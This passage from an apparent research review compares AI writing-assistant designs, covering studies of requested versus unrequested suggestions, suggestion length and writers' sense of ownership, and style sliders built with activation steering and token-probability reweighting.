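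### The closest comparison so far

Yoshida, Tateno and colleagues (2026), in *AToM CoWriter*, came closer to comparing requested with unrequested help. They built a short-story editor that tracks how a writer types, deletes and scrolls. It uses this and the draft to guess which part of the work she is doing, such as finding ideas, organizing them or revising. When she has typed nothing for 20 seconds, the system chooses up to three of fourteen kinds of help and prepares suggestions in the background. A small dot appears when they are ready, and she can choose whether to open them.

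Eleven engineers from one company each wrote two stories, with 20 to 25 minutes for each. For one story they had automatic suggestions, a "Help" button that produced suggestions without a typed instruction, and a chat window. For the other they had only the chat window and had to describe what they wanted. The conditions therefore differed in both who started the help and whether the writer had to explain the problem, and the "proactive" condition also included an on-demand button. Yoshida and colleagues say they combined these on purpose, because their main aim was to spare writers from composing instructions.

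The researchers expected system-initiated suggestions to reduce writers' sense of ownership, but found no significant difference in ownership or in how much control writers felt they had. The one clear change was that writers rated expressiveness, part of a standard questionnaire about support for creativity, higher with system-initiated suggestions. Workload was about the same, which is surprising if writing a request takes as much effort as advocates of proactive help assume, since writers could avoid that effort when the system made suggestions on its own.

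Finding no difference among 11 people is weak evidence that none exists. If the gap between each person's two ratings had a standard deviation of 2 points on the study's 10-point scale, the average gap would have a margin of error of about 1.3 points either way, and the study could easily miss a real drop of one point. The wording of the ownership item also matters. People were asked whether the tool let them create content based on their own intentions and ideas, and a writer could agree with that while feeling that the finished text was not quite hers.

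The interview responses were more divided than the averages. One engineer said the thought process itself had value and that proactive support was unnecessary. Another called the system meddlesome but liked knowing that it was thinking in the background, and called this a very selfish feeling. A third welcomed suggestions about phrasing but felt that unrequested ideas about the theme invaded "my territory". Others felt no loss because they had the final say over what went into the text.

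*Where Do I 'Add the Egg'?* gives reason to expect such differences. Some writers in that study felt in control because they could give the AI commands. Others felt in control because they could keep writing in their usual way, and one pointed to the sentences they had deleted. Unrequested help weakens the first kind of writer's sense of control but may not affect the second's, so the average across both can stay the same even when it changes for individuals.

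Part of the irritation came from the 20-second rule. In a preliminary study, 16 engineers wrote stories without AI and reported 152 moments when they felt stuck. They typically paused for 76 seconds before reporting this when they were setting goals for the story, 27 seconds when they were looking for ideas and 12 seconds when they were evaluating what they had written. A suggestion that always appeared after 20 seconds would interrupt many people who were still thinking about their goals and come too late for many who were evaluating their text.

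#### Are unrequested suggestions easier to reject?

Yoshida and colleagues offer two explanations for why ownership did not fall. One is that requested and unrequested suggestions appeared in the same place, so writers often couldn't tell them apart. The other is that unrequested suggestions are easier to reject because the writer has put no effort into getting them. After working on an instruction, she may feel that she ought to use the result, even if it isn't quite what she wanted. If so, writers could be less free when they ask for help than when the system offers it.

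They present this as a hypothesis for others to test, and the existing evidence doesn't settle it. Students with the GPT-3 add-on accepted a larger share of the suggestions they asked for than the Smart Compose group accepted of those they were given. A reluctance to waste effort could explain this difference, but so could asking at the right moments or getting longer suggestions.

Joshi and Vogel found in *Writing with AI Lowers Psychological Ownership, but Longer Prompts Can Help* (2024) that people who wrote longer instructions felt more ownership of the resulting text. In a follow-up experiment, people had to hold down the submit button for a time that shrank as their instruction grew, and they wrote longer instructions with delays of 20 or 60 seconds. Effort spent on asking thus seems to make the result feel more like one's own. This is compatible with the hypothesis, since the same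 effort could make a text both harder to throw away and more "mine". But it would mean that sparing writers the effort reduces their sense of ownership, even if it makes rejection easier.

Researchers could test the hypothesis directly with a simple experiment. All participants would write instructions for the model. Half would then see the model's answer presented as the reply to their request, and the other half would see the same text presented as an unrelated suggestion. If the hypothesis is right, the first group should keep more of the bad text.

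The same paper reports a second experiment, with ten other engineers, that tested whether information about typing and scrolling improved the choice of help. People opened 20.5% of the suggestions shown in the text with this information and 7.4% without it, but the difference was no longer statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. All ten engineers had the automatic suggestions, so the experiment provides no evidence about on-demand help.

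### Starting help and changing the document

Zhang, Davis and colleagues followed 16 employees of a large software company for a week as they wrote whatever they liked, from technical documents to fiction. The writers set up their own assistants, called "thought partners", and chose when each could offer suggestions. When a partner had a suggestion, a small tag appeared beside the text and faded after 15 seconds. Clicking the tag opened the suggestion, which was phrased as a question. If the writer then clicked "Help Me Write", the partner inserted or revised text in the document, and the writer could accept the change or undo it.

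The partners stepped in 1,100 times. What the writers did depended on what had set off the suggestion:

| What set it off | Ignored | Opened, no edit requested | Edit requested | Number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A pause in typing | 64% | 23% | 12% | 660 |
| The end of a sentence | 56% | 15% | 29% | 295 |
| Selecting some text | 35% | 10% | 54% | 145 |
| All | 58% | 20% | 22% | 1,100 |

Writers ignored most suggestions, and said they did so by continuing to type. They were far more receptive after selecting a passage. Selecting text is close to making a request, since it shows the system where the writer's attention is. But people who select a sentence may also have already decided to change it.

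Fewer than one in five of the unrequested suggestions led to the AI's text staying in the document, although writers accepted 84% of the edits they asked for. They asked for edits mostly when they knew what they wanted to say but were struggling with the wording, or when they had already developed an idea with the AI partner. They were reluctant to ask when the partner's job was to challenge them. One participant thought the edit button should sometimes be missing, because people would otherwise always click it.

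From these observations Zhang, Davis and colleagues propose that designers "separate the initiation of support from the authority to modify the document". A system might be free to offer an idea or a question unasked, while any insertion or rewriting would need a deliberate act by the writer. This treats as two settings what people usually discuss as one, and the designs in the other experiments fall into place around it:

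| | Text enters only when the user accepts it | Text enters the draft at once |
|---|---|---|
| **The user starts** | The "Ask AI" button of Zhang, Bu and Dhillon; the GPT-3 add-on | A command that rewrites a selected paragraph in place |
| **The system starts** | Smart Compose; the phrase lists; the completions of Yin and colleagues | Continuous text in *Suggestion Lists vs. Continuous Generation* |

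Moving from left to right in the table takes away the user's authority over the text, while moving from top to bottom leaves it intact but may disrupt her concentration somewhat. A request button alone therefore doesn't guarantee authority, because a tool can wait for a command and then replace a whole paragraph.

The experiments give more support for letting users work suggestions into the text themselves than for letting them decide when suggestions appear. In *Suggestion Lists vs. Continuous Generation*, a small study with an old model, people felt less like authors when the system wrote continuous text than when it offered lists, although both appeared unrequested. Another experiment had a similar result. People felt more ownership when they worked suggestions into the text by hand than when the system did it for them, according to a review of earlier work in *Interaction Techniques that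 Encourage Longer Prompts Can Improve Psychological Ownership* (2025). The two studies that compared requested with unrequested help, by Pereira and colleagues and by Yoshida and colleagues, did not find that unrequested help lowers ownership. Neither isolated the effect, though, and a larger, better-controlled experiment might still find one.

The thought-partner study had no group with on-demand help, so it didn't test the effect of who starts a suggestion. All its participants used AI for writing at least weekly, and the paper makes no causal claims. Several participants said the design left them in charge, and one said the questions gave "the impression that I have still everything under control".

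Zhang, Davis and colleagues warn that unrequested suggestions may shape what writers notice and which directions they pursue, even when writers keep the right to edit. A question about withholding the rent would leave Nora's email unchanged, but she would now have that option in mind.

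## Experiments on how much text the assistant supplies

In Pereira, Komarlu and Mobeirek's comparison, students who got a few words at a time felt more ownership than those who inserted several sentences at once. The length of a suggestion may therefore matter more than whether the writer or the assistant starts it. Two other experiments with GPT-3 varied the length but showed text only when the writer asked for it.

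### Sentences, paragraphs and whole drafts

Dhillon, Molaei and colleagues (2024), in *Shaping Human-AI Collaboration*, asked 131 people to write three argumentative texts of at least 250 words each. They wrote one without help. For another, pressing Tab showed up to five versions of the next sentence, each up to 30 tokens long. For the remaining text, Tab showed versions of the next paragraph, up to 150 tokens long. The researchers watched over video with screens shared, so that nobody could use another AI tool.

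| Change from writing unaided | Next sentence | Next paragraph |
|---|---|---|
| Quality (1 to 7) | −0.29 | +0.18 |
| Words per unit of time | No reliable change | About a sixth more |
| Ownership (1 to 20) | −3.7 | −5.7 |
| Satisfaction (1 to 20) | −2.1 | −1.9 |
| Workload (1 to 20) | No reliable change | No reliable change |

Dhillon and colleagues call the effect on quality and productivity U-shaped because both fell with a little help and rose with more, although the drop in productivity was too small to distinguish from no change. They propose that sentence suggestions made writers switch constantly between composing and judging isolated fragments, while a paragraph gave them a structure to adapt. Nearly all of the gain in quality came from the third of participants who did not write regularly. Regular writers improved by only 0.07 points, and the sample included too few professionals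 to say much about them.

Ownership fell as the assistant supplied more text, instead of following the U. Unaided writers rated their ownership at about 19 out of 20. Sentence suggestions lowered the rating by 3.7 points and paragraph suggestions lowered it by another 2, so people felt least ownership in the condition that produced the best texts. They were also less satisfied with both kinds of assisted text than with text they wrote unaided. Dhillon and colleagues suggest that people value a result more when they have worked for it, but that explanation fits poorly with participants' workload ratings, which were about the same in all three conditions.

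The order of the tasks weakens the case for the U-shaped pattern. Participants followed one of three sequences. The paragraph task came right after the sentence task in two of them and first in the third. Dhillon and colleagues found that texts written right after the sentence task were better, and took this as a sign that practice with short suggestions helps. But participants had paragraph suggestions when they wrote all of those texts, so the benefit of practice can't be separated from the benefit of longer suggestions.

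An earlier experiment also found that writers lost some agency when suggestions were longer. In *Comparing Sentence-Level Suggestions to Message-Level Suggestions in AI-Mediated Communication*, Fu, Newman and colleagues (2023) had 120 people act as a legislator's staff and answer three emails from constituents. A third wrote unaided. Another third could type "@" to choose among five suggested sentences, and the rest could click "Generate" to get a complete draft.

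People given complete drafts finished all three replies in 8.5 minutes on average, compared with 15.8 minutes for those given suggested sentences and 16.4 for those without help. They were also more satisfied with the assistance than the sentence group, and outside readers found their replies more helpful. But the sentence group had a stronger sense of agency. Suggestions supplied 51% of the text in its replies, compared with 76% in replies that began as complete drafts. People sent about a quarter of the complete drafts unchanged.

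The two tools differed in how they presented text as well as in its length, and the difference in presentation could have affected agency by itself. One tool listed sentences in a menu for the writer to pick from, while the other put a draft straight into the editor. Reza and colleagues found that writers felt text inserted directly by AI encroached on their ownership, whereas one writer said a suggestion in a pop-up window would not affect ownership.

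Even so, these experiments are better evidence that length matters than the earlier comparisons are that timing does. In both experiments, writers received suggestions only on request, and longer suggestions left them with less ownership or agency. Nobody has yet varied length and timing in the same experiment, so we can't say which matters more.

### Questions instead of sentences

An assistant can also help without supplying any wording. *Supporting Without Taking Over* compared help with and without supplied wording in gratitude writing, an exercise psychologists use to improve well-being. Its 401 participants spent at least 15 minutes writing either a letter of thanks or a private reflection on what they were grateful for.

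Half of these writers had "co-writing", in which GPT-4o suggested a continuation of the text after a pause of about one second and the writer pressed Tab to accept it. They could also click a button for direct advice on what to write. The other half had "scaffolding", in which the model generated questions in a side panel, such as how a friendship had affected a hobby. The questions appeared on request or after 20 seconds without typing. Writers couldn't use the questions as text, so they had to think of an answer and put it into words themselves.

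Participants rated co-writing as more usable and a better overall experience than scaffolding, and it increased their positive feelings more. Scaffolding left writers with more ownership on one measure, in which they placed a marker on a 200-point line between "Me" and "AI". People writing reflections placed the marker about 22 points closer to "Me" with scaffolding than with co-writing. The difference was not statistically significant among people writing letters.

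However, the two groups did not differ reliably on the separate questionnaire about ownership. The two ownership measures need not agree, because someone can consider a text entirely her own and still credit the AI with part of it. The groups also did not differ in how much control they felt, on either the questionnaire or the line. About one in five participants in each group mentioned, without being asked, that the help was optional and left them in control.

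The gap between where the two groups placed the marker on the line may not come entirely from the absence of suggested wording. The questions arrived much later than the completions, and in a different part of the screen. Some scaffolding participants may have had little help, since 16% reported that the assistant was missing, offline or showing errors, compared with 11% in co-writing. People who wrote alone would naturally place the marker near "Me". But the questions did have some effect, as 12% of the scaffolding group said that the help made them think more deeply, compared with 2% of the co-writing group.

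### Uptake and felt control

Within the co-writing group, people who accepted a larger share of the suggestions reported less ownership and less control. The researchers measured this with a rank correlation, which runs from −1 (people who accept more always report less) to +1 (people who accept more always report more). The correlation with ownership was −0.43 on the line and −0.24 on the questionnaire. For control, it was −0.24 and −0.29, respectively. People who accepted more also had a slightly better opinion of the tool (+0.22).

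The experiment can't show that accepting text makes people feel less in control. The researchers randomly assigned people to co-writing, but the participants decided for themselves how much to accept, and those who accepted a lot may have differed from the start. A person with little to say about gratitude may feel unsure of her direction and accept suggestions for that reason. Someone who took part only for the payment may accept whatever appears and feel no attachment to the result.

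Another difficulty is that the researchers counted a suggestion as rejected when the writer kept typing. They calculated the acceptance rate by dividing accepted suggestions by all those accepted or rejected, so a writer who often pauses for a second and then carries on will have many rejections. If such writers also tend to know what they want to say, they will have low acceptance rates and feel in control, regardless of how the suggestions affect them.

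Part of the relation may exist because participants accurately report who wrote the text. A participant who let the model write several sentences has good reason to move the marker towards "AI" on a line that divides the credit. This can't explain the correlation on the control questionnaire, which was weaker, because that questionnaire is about her own influence.

To find out whether uptake lowers ownership, researchers would have to vary uptake at random, for instance by giving better suggestions to a randomly chosen group. Zhang, Bu and Dhillon's style matching came close. It raised both uptake and ownership, but it also made the text sound more like the writer, so it doesn't show that uptake is harmless.

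### Designs that supply less finished text

Between a question and a finished sentence there is room for help that gives the writer part of the work to do.

Arnold and Kim (2025), in *Interaction-Required Suggestions for Control, Ownership, and Awareness in Human-AI Co-Writing*, propose two designs. In one, the writer asks for a revision and has to enter it herself. If Nora asked for a firmer version of her email to the landlord, she would see an empty box with a few buttons above it, each offering the next word or short phrase. She could tap one or type something else, and the buttons would change to follow her choice. In the other, the program highlights places where an edit might serve the writer's goal. Hovering over a highlighted word shows an alternative, which often hints at a different direction for the sentence and can't simply replace the word. The writer makes the edit by hand.

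Arnold and Kim describe the difference from ordinary assistants with an "amplification ratio":

amplification ratio = entropy of the system's output / entropy of the user's input

Entropy here measures information in bits. A choice between two equally likely options is one bit, and a choice among four is two bits. Suppose a sentence contains 60 bits. A writer who is equally likely to accept or reject the whole sentence supplies one bit, so the ratio of the sentence's information to hers is 60. If she instead builds it by choosing twelve times among four equally likely buttons, she supplies 24 bits, and the ratio falls to 2.5. A writer who always taps the first button supplies almost no information, however often she taps, because her choices are completely predictable.

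In this design case study, only Arnold, Kim and a few others tried the prototypes. They found both prototypes useful for trimming and clarifying sentences, but not for reorganizing a document. They did not measure control or ownership, and they acknowledge that a hurried writer could still accept the model's words without thinking.

Chen, Rau and Ma (2025), in *LLM Asks, You Write*, tested two modes of AI writing help with 16 people from Tsinghua University. Each participant wrote two short pieces about personal experience, in up to ten minutes each. In the ordinary mode, participants told the model what to generate. In the guided mode, the model asked questions and sometimes offered ideas, while the participant wrote the draft.

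With guidance, people spent 57% of their time on operations that were mostly writing, up from 39%. Their average agency score rose from 5.24 to 5.79 and their average ownership score from 3.47 to 4.19, while their workload stayed about the same. They also assigned the model less responsibility for the text, 23 points compared with 37.

Two days later, the participants reread what they had written. They rated the guided pieces as more authentic (76.5 compared with 68.9) and easier to reproduce (64.4 compared with 53.1). The difference in how familiar the texts felt was not statistically significant. Participants were not asked about ownership again, so the follow-up doesn't show whether that gain lasted.

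The guided mode did not limit how much text the model could produce. When a participant asked, the model turned the whole draft into a polished version. Participants may therefore have felt more ownership because they had written the first draft, even when the model supplied much of the final wording. This explanation is tentative because the study had only 16 people and ten-minute tasks, but it suggests that the amount of text the model supplied was not the main cause.

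In *AnchoredAI* (2025), Lou, Crowley and colleagues used the model only as a reviewer. Their system attaches short comments to particular passages in Microsoft Word, and the writer has to decide how to respond to each comment and make any changes. To compare it with a chat window, they had 22 students revise other people's essays using both tools. Each student had eight minutes to correct the language of one essay and eight to improve the structure of another.

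Chat replies averaged about 300 words, while comments averaged 29 words each, with about 14 or 15 comments per task. Students pasted about equally often from both tools, but pasted far more text at a time from the chat. When correcting language, they pasted 199 words at a time from the chat and 35 from the comments, and changed 22.5% of the essay with the chat and 6.8% with the comments. When improving structure, they still pasted more from the chat but changed a similar share of the essay with both tools.

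With comments, average agreement that they had been in control rose from 3.5 to 4.1, and that they were the main contributor to the revision from 2.3 to 4.0. Both ratings apply only to the revision, since somebody else had written the essay. Working with comments was also much harder, with ratings of mental demand rising from 52 to 81 out of 100 and effort from 41 to 73. Lou and colleagues regard the extra effort as desirable because it made students think about each change. But because the students who pasted less also worked harder, the experiment can't show which of the two made them feel more in control.

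### Does a length limit protect ownership?

Limiting suggestions to a sentence may reduce writers' loss of ownership, but it clearly doesn't prevent it. In Dhillon and colleagues' experiment, the loss was about two thirds as large with sentence suggestions as with paragraph suggestions. Zhang, Bu and Dhillon used the same 30-token limit, and ownership still fell by about one point on a 7-point scale.

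One reason is that limiting each suggestion does not limit the total. *Content-Driven Local Response* (Zindulka, Goller and colleagues, 2025) describes an email app in which people reply by tapping a sentence in the message they received, then typing an answer or choosing a suggested one. In an early trial with 17 people, 30% of the replies consisted entirely of unedited suggested sentences. The later version also offered to improve the whole message. In an experiment with 126 people, it fell between typing by hand and generating a full reply, and the amount of AI help people used varied widely.

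Joshi and Vogel came closest to separating the length of the AI's text from the writer's effort. In the first experiment of *Writing with AI Lowers Psychological Ownership, but Longer Prompts Can Help*, 31 people produced four stories of 150 to 200 words each. They wrote one story themselves. For the others, the model wrote the story from a prompt whose length the researchers controlled. Participants rated ownership and mental demand from 1 to 7:

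| What the participant typed | Ownership | Mental demand |
|---|---|---|
| 3 words | 1.80 | 1.61 |
| 50 to 100 words | 3.90 | 2.68 |
| 150 to 200 words | 4.57 | 3.90 |
| The whole story, without AI | 6.29 | 4.10 |

In the first three rows, the model supplied about the same amount of text, yet ownership rose by almost 2.8 points, so the length of the AI's contribution can't explain the rise. Effort doesn't fully explain ownership either. Writing the longest prompt was about as demanding as writing the story and took nearly as many words, but ownership was still 1.7 points lower when the model produced the final version.

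Longer prompts also put more of the writer's own plot into the story, so the gain could come from effort or from ideas. Joshi and Vogel's later paper, *Interaction Techniques that Encourage Longer Prompts Can Improve Psychological Ownership*, helps somewhat to separate the two. Its 29 participants could submit a short prompt only after holding down a button for up to a minute or moving a slider up and down as many as 225 times. Median ownership rose from 28 out of 100 with an ordinary button to 41 with holding the button and 47.5 with the slider. In a second experiment with 30 other people, the program also suggested questions to answer in the prompt. Typical prompts with either technique were then about 150 words long, over 100 more than before, but ownership was not reliably higher than in the first experiment.

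Joshi and Vogel found that mental demand predicted writers' sense of ownership better than prompt length or the other influences they compared. This suggests that effort matters more than the amount of input the writer provides. However, everyone used the ordinary button first, so some of the increase in ownership could come from getting used to the task.

An experiment to separate the effects of suggestion length and effort would have to vary each independently while keeping the total amount of AI text the same. Suppose everyone writes a 300-word text in which the model supplies 150 words. Half of the participants receive those words as five separate sentences and half as one paragraph. Within each half, some insert the text with a keystroke and others have to copy it by typing, which adds work but no new ideas. If short suggestions themselves protect people's sense of ownership, participants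 who receive sentences should report more ownership whether they press a key or type. If effort protects it, those who type should report more ownership at both lengths. Copying takes little thought, so another group should have to write down a reason for keeping each 30 words before inserting them.

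## User studies of sliders for length, formality and style

In the experiments described so far, researchers fixed how much text the assistant supplied. A slider lets the writer make part of that decision, and can also control style, such as how formal or warm the text is. A typed instruction can easily overshoot. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Words to Widgets for Controllable LLM Generation*, quote a participant who asked a chatbot for a shorter text, hoping for about half the length, and got a fifth. She could only add more adverbs to her instruction to try to bring the length back up.

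### How a slider changes text

Suppose Nora drags a formality slider from 4 to 6 on a 7-point scale. The program has to turn that number into different sentences, and designers commonly do this in three ways.

The simplest way to implement a slider is to rewrite the prompt: the program adds an instruction such as "formality: 6/7" and asks the model for a new draft. Masson, Kim and Chevalier (2024) used this method in *Textoshop*, a text editor modeled on drawing software, where writers choose a tone from a picker as they would choose a color. People edited more successfully with it than with existing tools, and preferred it. Rewriting the prompt works with any language model, but the model has to interpret what 6 out of 7 means.

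A program can also generate several versions in advance and let the slider select one. The text then changes instantly, and moving the slider back restores the exact earlier wording. But each added slider multiplies the number of versions needed, so with five positions per slider, one slider needs five versions and three need 125.

Activation steering adds a direction associated with formality to the model's activations, the lists of numbers that represent the text inside the model. The slider sets how strongly the direction is added. This requires access to the activations, so researchers use open models, usually small ones.

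Zhang, Liu and colleagues use a fourth method, which changes the probability of each word and which their own study illustrates best.

### DimSteer, step by step

Mallavarapu and Gu's editor DimSteer (October 2026) uses activation steering and also selects which sliders to offer. If a model writes the same email many times, the differences between the drafts show some of the ways the email could vary.

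When Nora enters her instruction, an open model called Qwen3.5-4B writes 30 drafts. The model processes text in successive layers. For each draft, the program records the activations at layer 21 and averages them over all the tokens. This gives one long list of numbers per draft, which we can picture as a point in a space with many dimensions.

Principal component analysis (PCA), a standard statistical method, then finds the direction in which the 30 points are most spread out, then the direction of greatest spread at right angles to that one, and so on. DimSteer keeps up to three of these directions. If Nora's drafts differ mainly in how stiff or chatty they are, the first direction will probably run from stiff to chatty. A property that hardly varies gets no slider, however much she cares about it, so DimSteer won't offer her a politeness slider if all 30 drafts are equally polite.

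To name each direction, DimSteer gives three drafts from each end to a second model, Llama 3, which supplies a label of one or two words and marks which end has more of that property. If two labels are nearly the same, DimSteer drops the slider that accounts for less of the variation.

When Nora moves the sliders, the model writes the email again. At each token, the program changes the activations at layer 21:

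h′ = h + ‖h‖ Σ αₖvₖ

Here h is the list of activations and ‖h‖ is its length, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. Each vₖ is the direction for slider k, scaled to length 1, and αₖ is that slider's position, between −1.5 and 1.5. At 0 the slider adds nothing, and at 1 it adds a vector as long as h. Mallavarapu and Gu chose the limits after trying values from −3 to 3 and checking whether the text stayed fluent and on task.

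Nora can also type in a property that the program missed, such as "politeness". Llama 3 then writes descriptions with and without the property. The program records Qwen's activations for both and subtracts one average from the other. The difference, scaled to length 1, becomes the direction for a custom slider.

### Why one slider can move two properties

The directions from PCA are at right angles, so moving the activations along one doesn't move them along another. A custom direction comes from a separate calculation and may point partly the same way as an existing one. The cosine of the angle between them measures this overlap and is 1 for identical directions, 0 for directions at right angles and −1 for opposite ones.

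Suppose Nora already has a "warmth" slider, her new politeness direction has a cosine of 0.4 with the warmth direction, and ‖h‖ is 10. When she moves politeness to 1 and leaves warmth at 0, the program pushes the activations 10 units along the politeness direction. This also moves them 10 × 0.4 = 4 units along the warmth direction, as far as setting the warmth slider to 0.4 would.

She can cancel the extra warmth by setting that slider to −0.4 (4 − 4 = 0), but this also reduces the movement along politeness to 10 − 4 × 0.4 = 8.4 units. To get the full 10 units of politeness with no change in warmth, she would need to set politeness to about 1.19 and warmth to about −0.48, which nobody would guess from the labels.

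This arithmetic describes the activations, but it doesn't always predict how the text changes. In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) steered three open models toward about 50 behaviors, one at a time, and had another model score the output on 67 behaviors. Between 33% and 50% of the pairs of steered and scored behaviors showed a side effect, typically a fifth to a quarter of a point on a four-point scale. The cosine between the two behaviors' directions explained at most 19% of the variation in these effects.

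The cosine between two steering directions is the same in either order, so it can't show that side effects often depend on which trait is steered. Steering one of the models toward thoroughness made it admit uncertainty more often, but steering it toward admitting uncertainty made it less thorough. Ong and colleagues also found that a single pattern, from terse to elaborate, accounted for about 64% of the variation. A slider for tone could therefore easily change how much an email explains, even if its direction is at right angles to every other slider's.

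Some properties are also easier to steer than others. Subbiah, Hall and McKeown (2026), in *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation*, tested 36 traits on two models. In both models, formal and informal tone were among the ten most steerable traits, while rhyme and screenplay format were among the ten least. These results are encouraging for a formality slider but less so for a panel of sliders, because the traits weakened when the researchers combined several steering vectors. Many also weakened when the task changed from answering short questions to writing emails and summaries.

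### What writers did with DimSteer

Mallavarapu and Gu tested DimSteer with 16 people who all had experience with prompts and used AI for writing at least a few times a week. Each person revised five drafts with sliders and the same five by typing instructions to the same model. Four drafts were the same for everyone: descriptions of a night market and a thunderstorm, a team message celebrating a project launch, and an urgent request for help with a software crash. The fifth came from the participant's own prompt. Half of the participants started with the sliders.

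| | Typed prompts | Sliders |
|---|---|---|
| Median workload (1 to 7) | 4.8 | 1.9 |
| Average minutes per task | 5.72 | 3.22 |
| Median revisions per task | 3.5 | 4.5 |
| Median self-rated success (1 to 7) | 6 | 6 |
| Felt more in control with it | 7 people | 9 people |
| Would rather use it for their own writing | 8 people | 8 people |

All 16 participants reported a lower workload and finished faster with sliders, even though the model took about 15 seconds to process each new slider position, which could add up to a minute of waiting per task. They made slightly more revisions with sliders, so they saved time and effort because each revision was easier.

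The equal success ratings are weaker evidence because participants judged their own results and no outside reader compared the texts. The model also rewrites the whole draft whenever someone moves a slider, and the study didn't check whether the rewrites kept the facts. If Nora makes her draft warmer, the new version might leave out the date the boiler failed.

Participants were nearly evenly divided on whether sliders or prompts made them feel more in control, even though the sliders clearly saved them effort. Those who preferred prompts valued the freedom to say exactly what they wanted. DimSteer normally lets people type instructions, but participants couldn't do so during the slider tasks. Each task offered only one to three ready-made sliders, though five people added custom ones. Several participants asked for sliders and prompts together, and testing that combination might have produced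 a clearer result.

The sliders also had effects that their labels didn't describe. Participants gave a median rating of 4.5 out of 7, not reliably above the midpoint, when asked whether a slider changed only what its label described. Thirteen participants used the comparison view to check what had changed, and nine kept it open throughout.

The study did not measure psychological ownership, the feeling that a text is one's own. Joshi and Vogel found that mental demand was the best predictor of this feeling. If that holds for sliders, a control that more than halves the workload could weaken writers' sense of ownership.

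### Do the sliders reveal wishes or suggest them?

All 16 participants agreed that the sliders offered changes they wanted to make. But 15 disagreed that they would have thought to ask for those changes in a prompt, and the other was neutral.

Mallavarapu and Gu conclude that sliders help people recognize wishes they can't put into words. Participants had to say what they wanted to change before they saw any sliders, and some of these statements fit the conclusion. One person wanted "more seriousness" in a workplace message and then recognized "Formality" as what they had meant. Another wanted a storm to feel more intense and uncomfortable but couldn't find a word for the idea, and then liked a slider called "Dissonance".

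An earlier test of the method also supports this reading. In *Sampling Reveals Style*, Mallavarapu and Gu (2026) asked eight people which "magic sliders" they would like for each of 20 writing prompts. About 73% of the directions that the program found in Qwen3.5-4B matched a request, so the method often finds properties people care about. However, the matching was generous, because a label such as "Snarkiness" could match "Sarcasm" and the program compared its labels with the pooled requests of all eight people. With another model, DeepSeek-7B, only 35% matched, because the drafts varied more in format than in style.

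But if people often ask for such properties without help, it is surprising that 15 of 16 participants said they would not have thought of them. In a small follow-up, eight other people saw only the labels of DimSteer's sliders for the four shared tasks and said they would have thought of 52% of them on their own. The participants in the main study may have underestimated themselves, since it is hard to judge what you would have thought of once you have seen the answer. The question also asked about all the changes together, so someone who would have thought of formality but not dissonance might still have disagreed.

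The other reading is that the sliders created the wishes. Someone content with her description of a night market may see a slider called "Vivid" and decide that the description could be more vivid. Participants also had a reason to find the changes worthwhile, because they had been told to revise a draft and had little except the sliders to do it with. In the follow-up, participants also judged labels that a commercial chatbot had proposed for the same tasks. They called 84% of these useful, compared with 81% of DimSteer's, which suggests that people may approve of almost any sensible property once they see its name.

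Each reading probably fits some cases. The person who chose "Dissonance" knew what they wanted but lacked a word for it. Another participant was "a little confused as to what to ask", then picked vividness and sensory detail from the panel, and may not have had a particular change in mind. Mallavarapu and Gu could have counted how often people chose a slider that matched the change they had announced beforehand, but they report only examples.

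The distinction may not matter to Nora if she only wants a better email. It does matter for her independence, because the sliders come from how the model's drafts happen to vary. If the drafts vary in urgency, she gets an urgency slider and may send a more urgent email than she intended. She still has authority over the text, because she made every choice herself.

### Sliders made from the writer's own words

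Malleable Prompting, a system that Zhang, Liu and colleagues introduced in April 2026, lets writers select a word in their prompt and turn it into a slider, such as "funny" in "Write a funny blog post". Writers can also make switches, menus and counters, for instance to set the number of paragraphs.

The slider works on the probabilities from which the model picks each token. The program calculates how likely a token is without the word "funny" in the prompt, p₀, and how likely it is with it, p₁. It then applies the slider's value λ, which runs from 0 to 3 in steps of 0.5:

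log p = log p₀ + λ(log p₁ − log p₀)

Suppose "glitter" has a 2% chance of being the next word without "funny" in the prompt and a 4% chance with it. At λ = 0 the chance is 2%, and at λ = 1 it is 4%, as with an ordinary prompt. It doubles to 8% at λ = 2 and again to 16% at λ = 3. A word that "funny" makes half as likely would fall from 4% to 2%, 1% and 0.5% at the same settings. The program then rescales the chances of all possible words so that they add up to 100%.

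This method needs no prepared direction, so it works for any phrase the writer selects. It also gave stronger control than a number in the prompt. On a seven-point scale, where a perfect slider would raise the strength of a property by 1 point per step, this method raised it by 0.61 points, as judged by a language model. Instructions such as "formality: 2/7" raised it by 0.32.

Twelve people who used chatbots daily for writing tried Malleable Prompting and an ordinary chat window with the same model. They had to reproduce target texts, such as an email in three versions for different readers, so they couldn't stop at the first acceptable draft. They matched an average of 3.61 of each target's four properties with Malleable Prompting and 3.31 with the chat window. They rated their sense of control at 6.25 out of 7 with Malleable Prompting, compared with 4.08 with the chat window.

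Participants felt much more in control, but the sliders may not have produced all of that gain. The system also highlighted the words each control had changed, showed earlier versions in a diagram and suggested further properties to adjust. The task also suited the system, because the researchers had built the targets from the same categories of preference that guided its design, such as tone, length and format.

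Participants then spent 15 minutes on writing of their own, and 96 of the 184 controls they created were sliders. More than half of those sliders were for tone and about a quarter were for length. Sliders accounted for 89% of the adjustments, because people tended to set a menu or a switch once and leave it.

In interviews, 11 of the 12 participants preferred the controls for writing where style was the main concern. Eight preferred plain prompts for simple, well-defined tasks, where setting up controls wasn't worth the effort. Five typed a new instruction when they wanted something no control covered. One said they had to test the maximum first for a property such as "professional", because a middle setting meant little until they had seen the extremes.

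#### A slider with a fixed property

*Steerable Chatbots* (Bo, Passarella-Ward and colleagues, 2025) found no such gain in people's sense of control. Its 14 participants asked a chatbot for advice on gifts, trips, restaurants and recipes. In one version, a slider steered the model's activations between two fixed ends, such as "budget" and "luxury", while people typed their questions as usual.

Participants rated their preferences beforehand, and answers produced with the slider matched those ratings more closely (correlation 0.46) than answers from prompting alone (0.11). But ratings of control, satisfaction and likelihood of future use did not differ significantly. In interviews, some people wanted to set their preferences themselves, while others preferred a version that inferred them from the conversation. Six people gave their highest rating for future use to the slider and five to the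 version that inferred preferences.

The results may differ because Malleable Prompting let people choose which properties got sliders, whereas the researchers chose them in *Steerable Chatbots* and the program chose them in DimSteer. A person who has already typed "funny" knows roughly what she means by it, but one of Bo and colleagues' participants doubted that the chatbot understood a preference the way the participant did. The studies differ in too many other ways to confirm this explanation.

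### Choosing among versions made in advance

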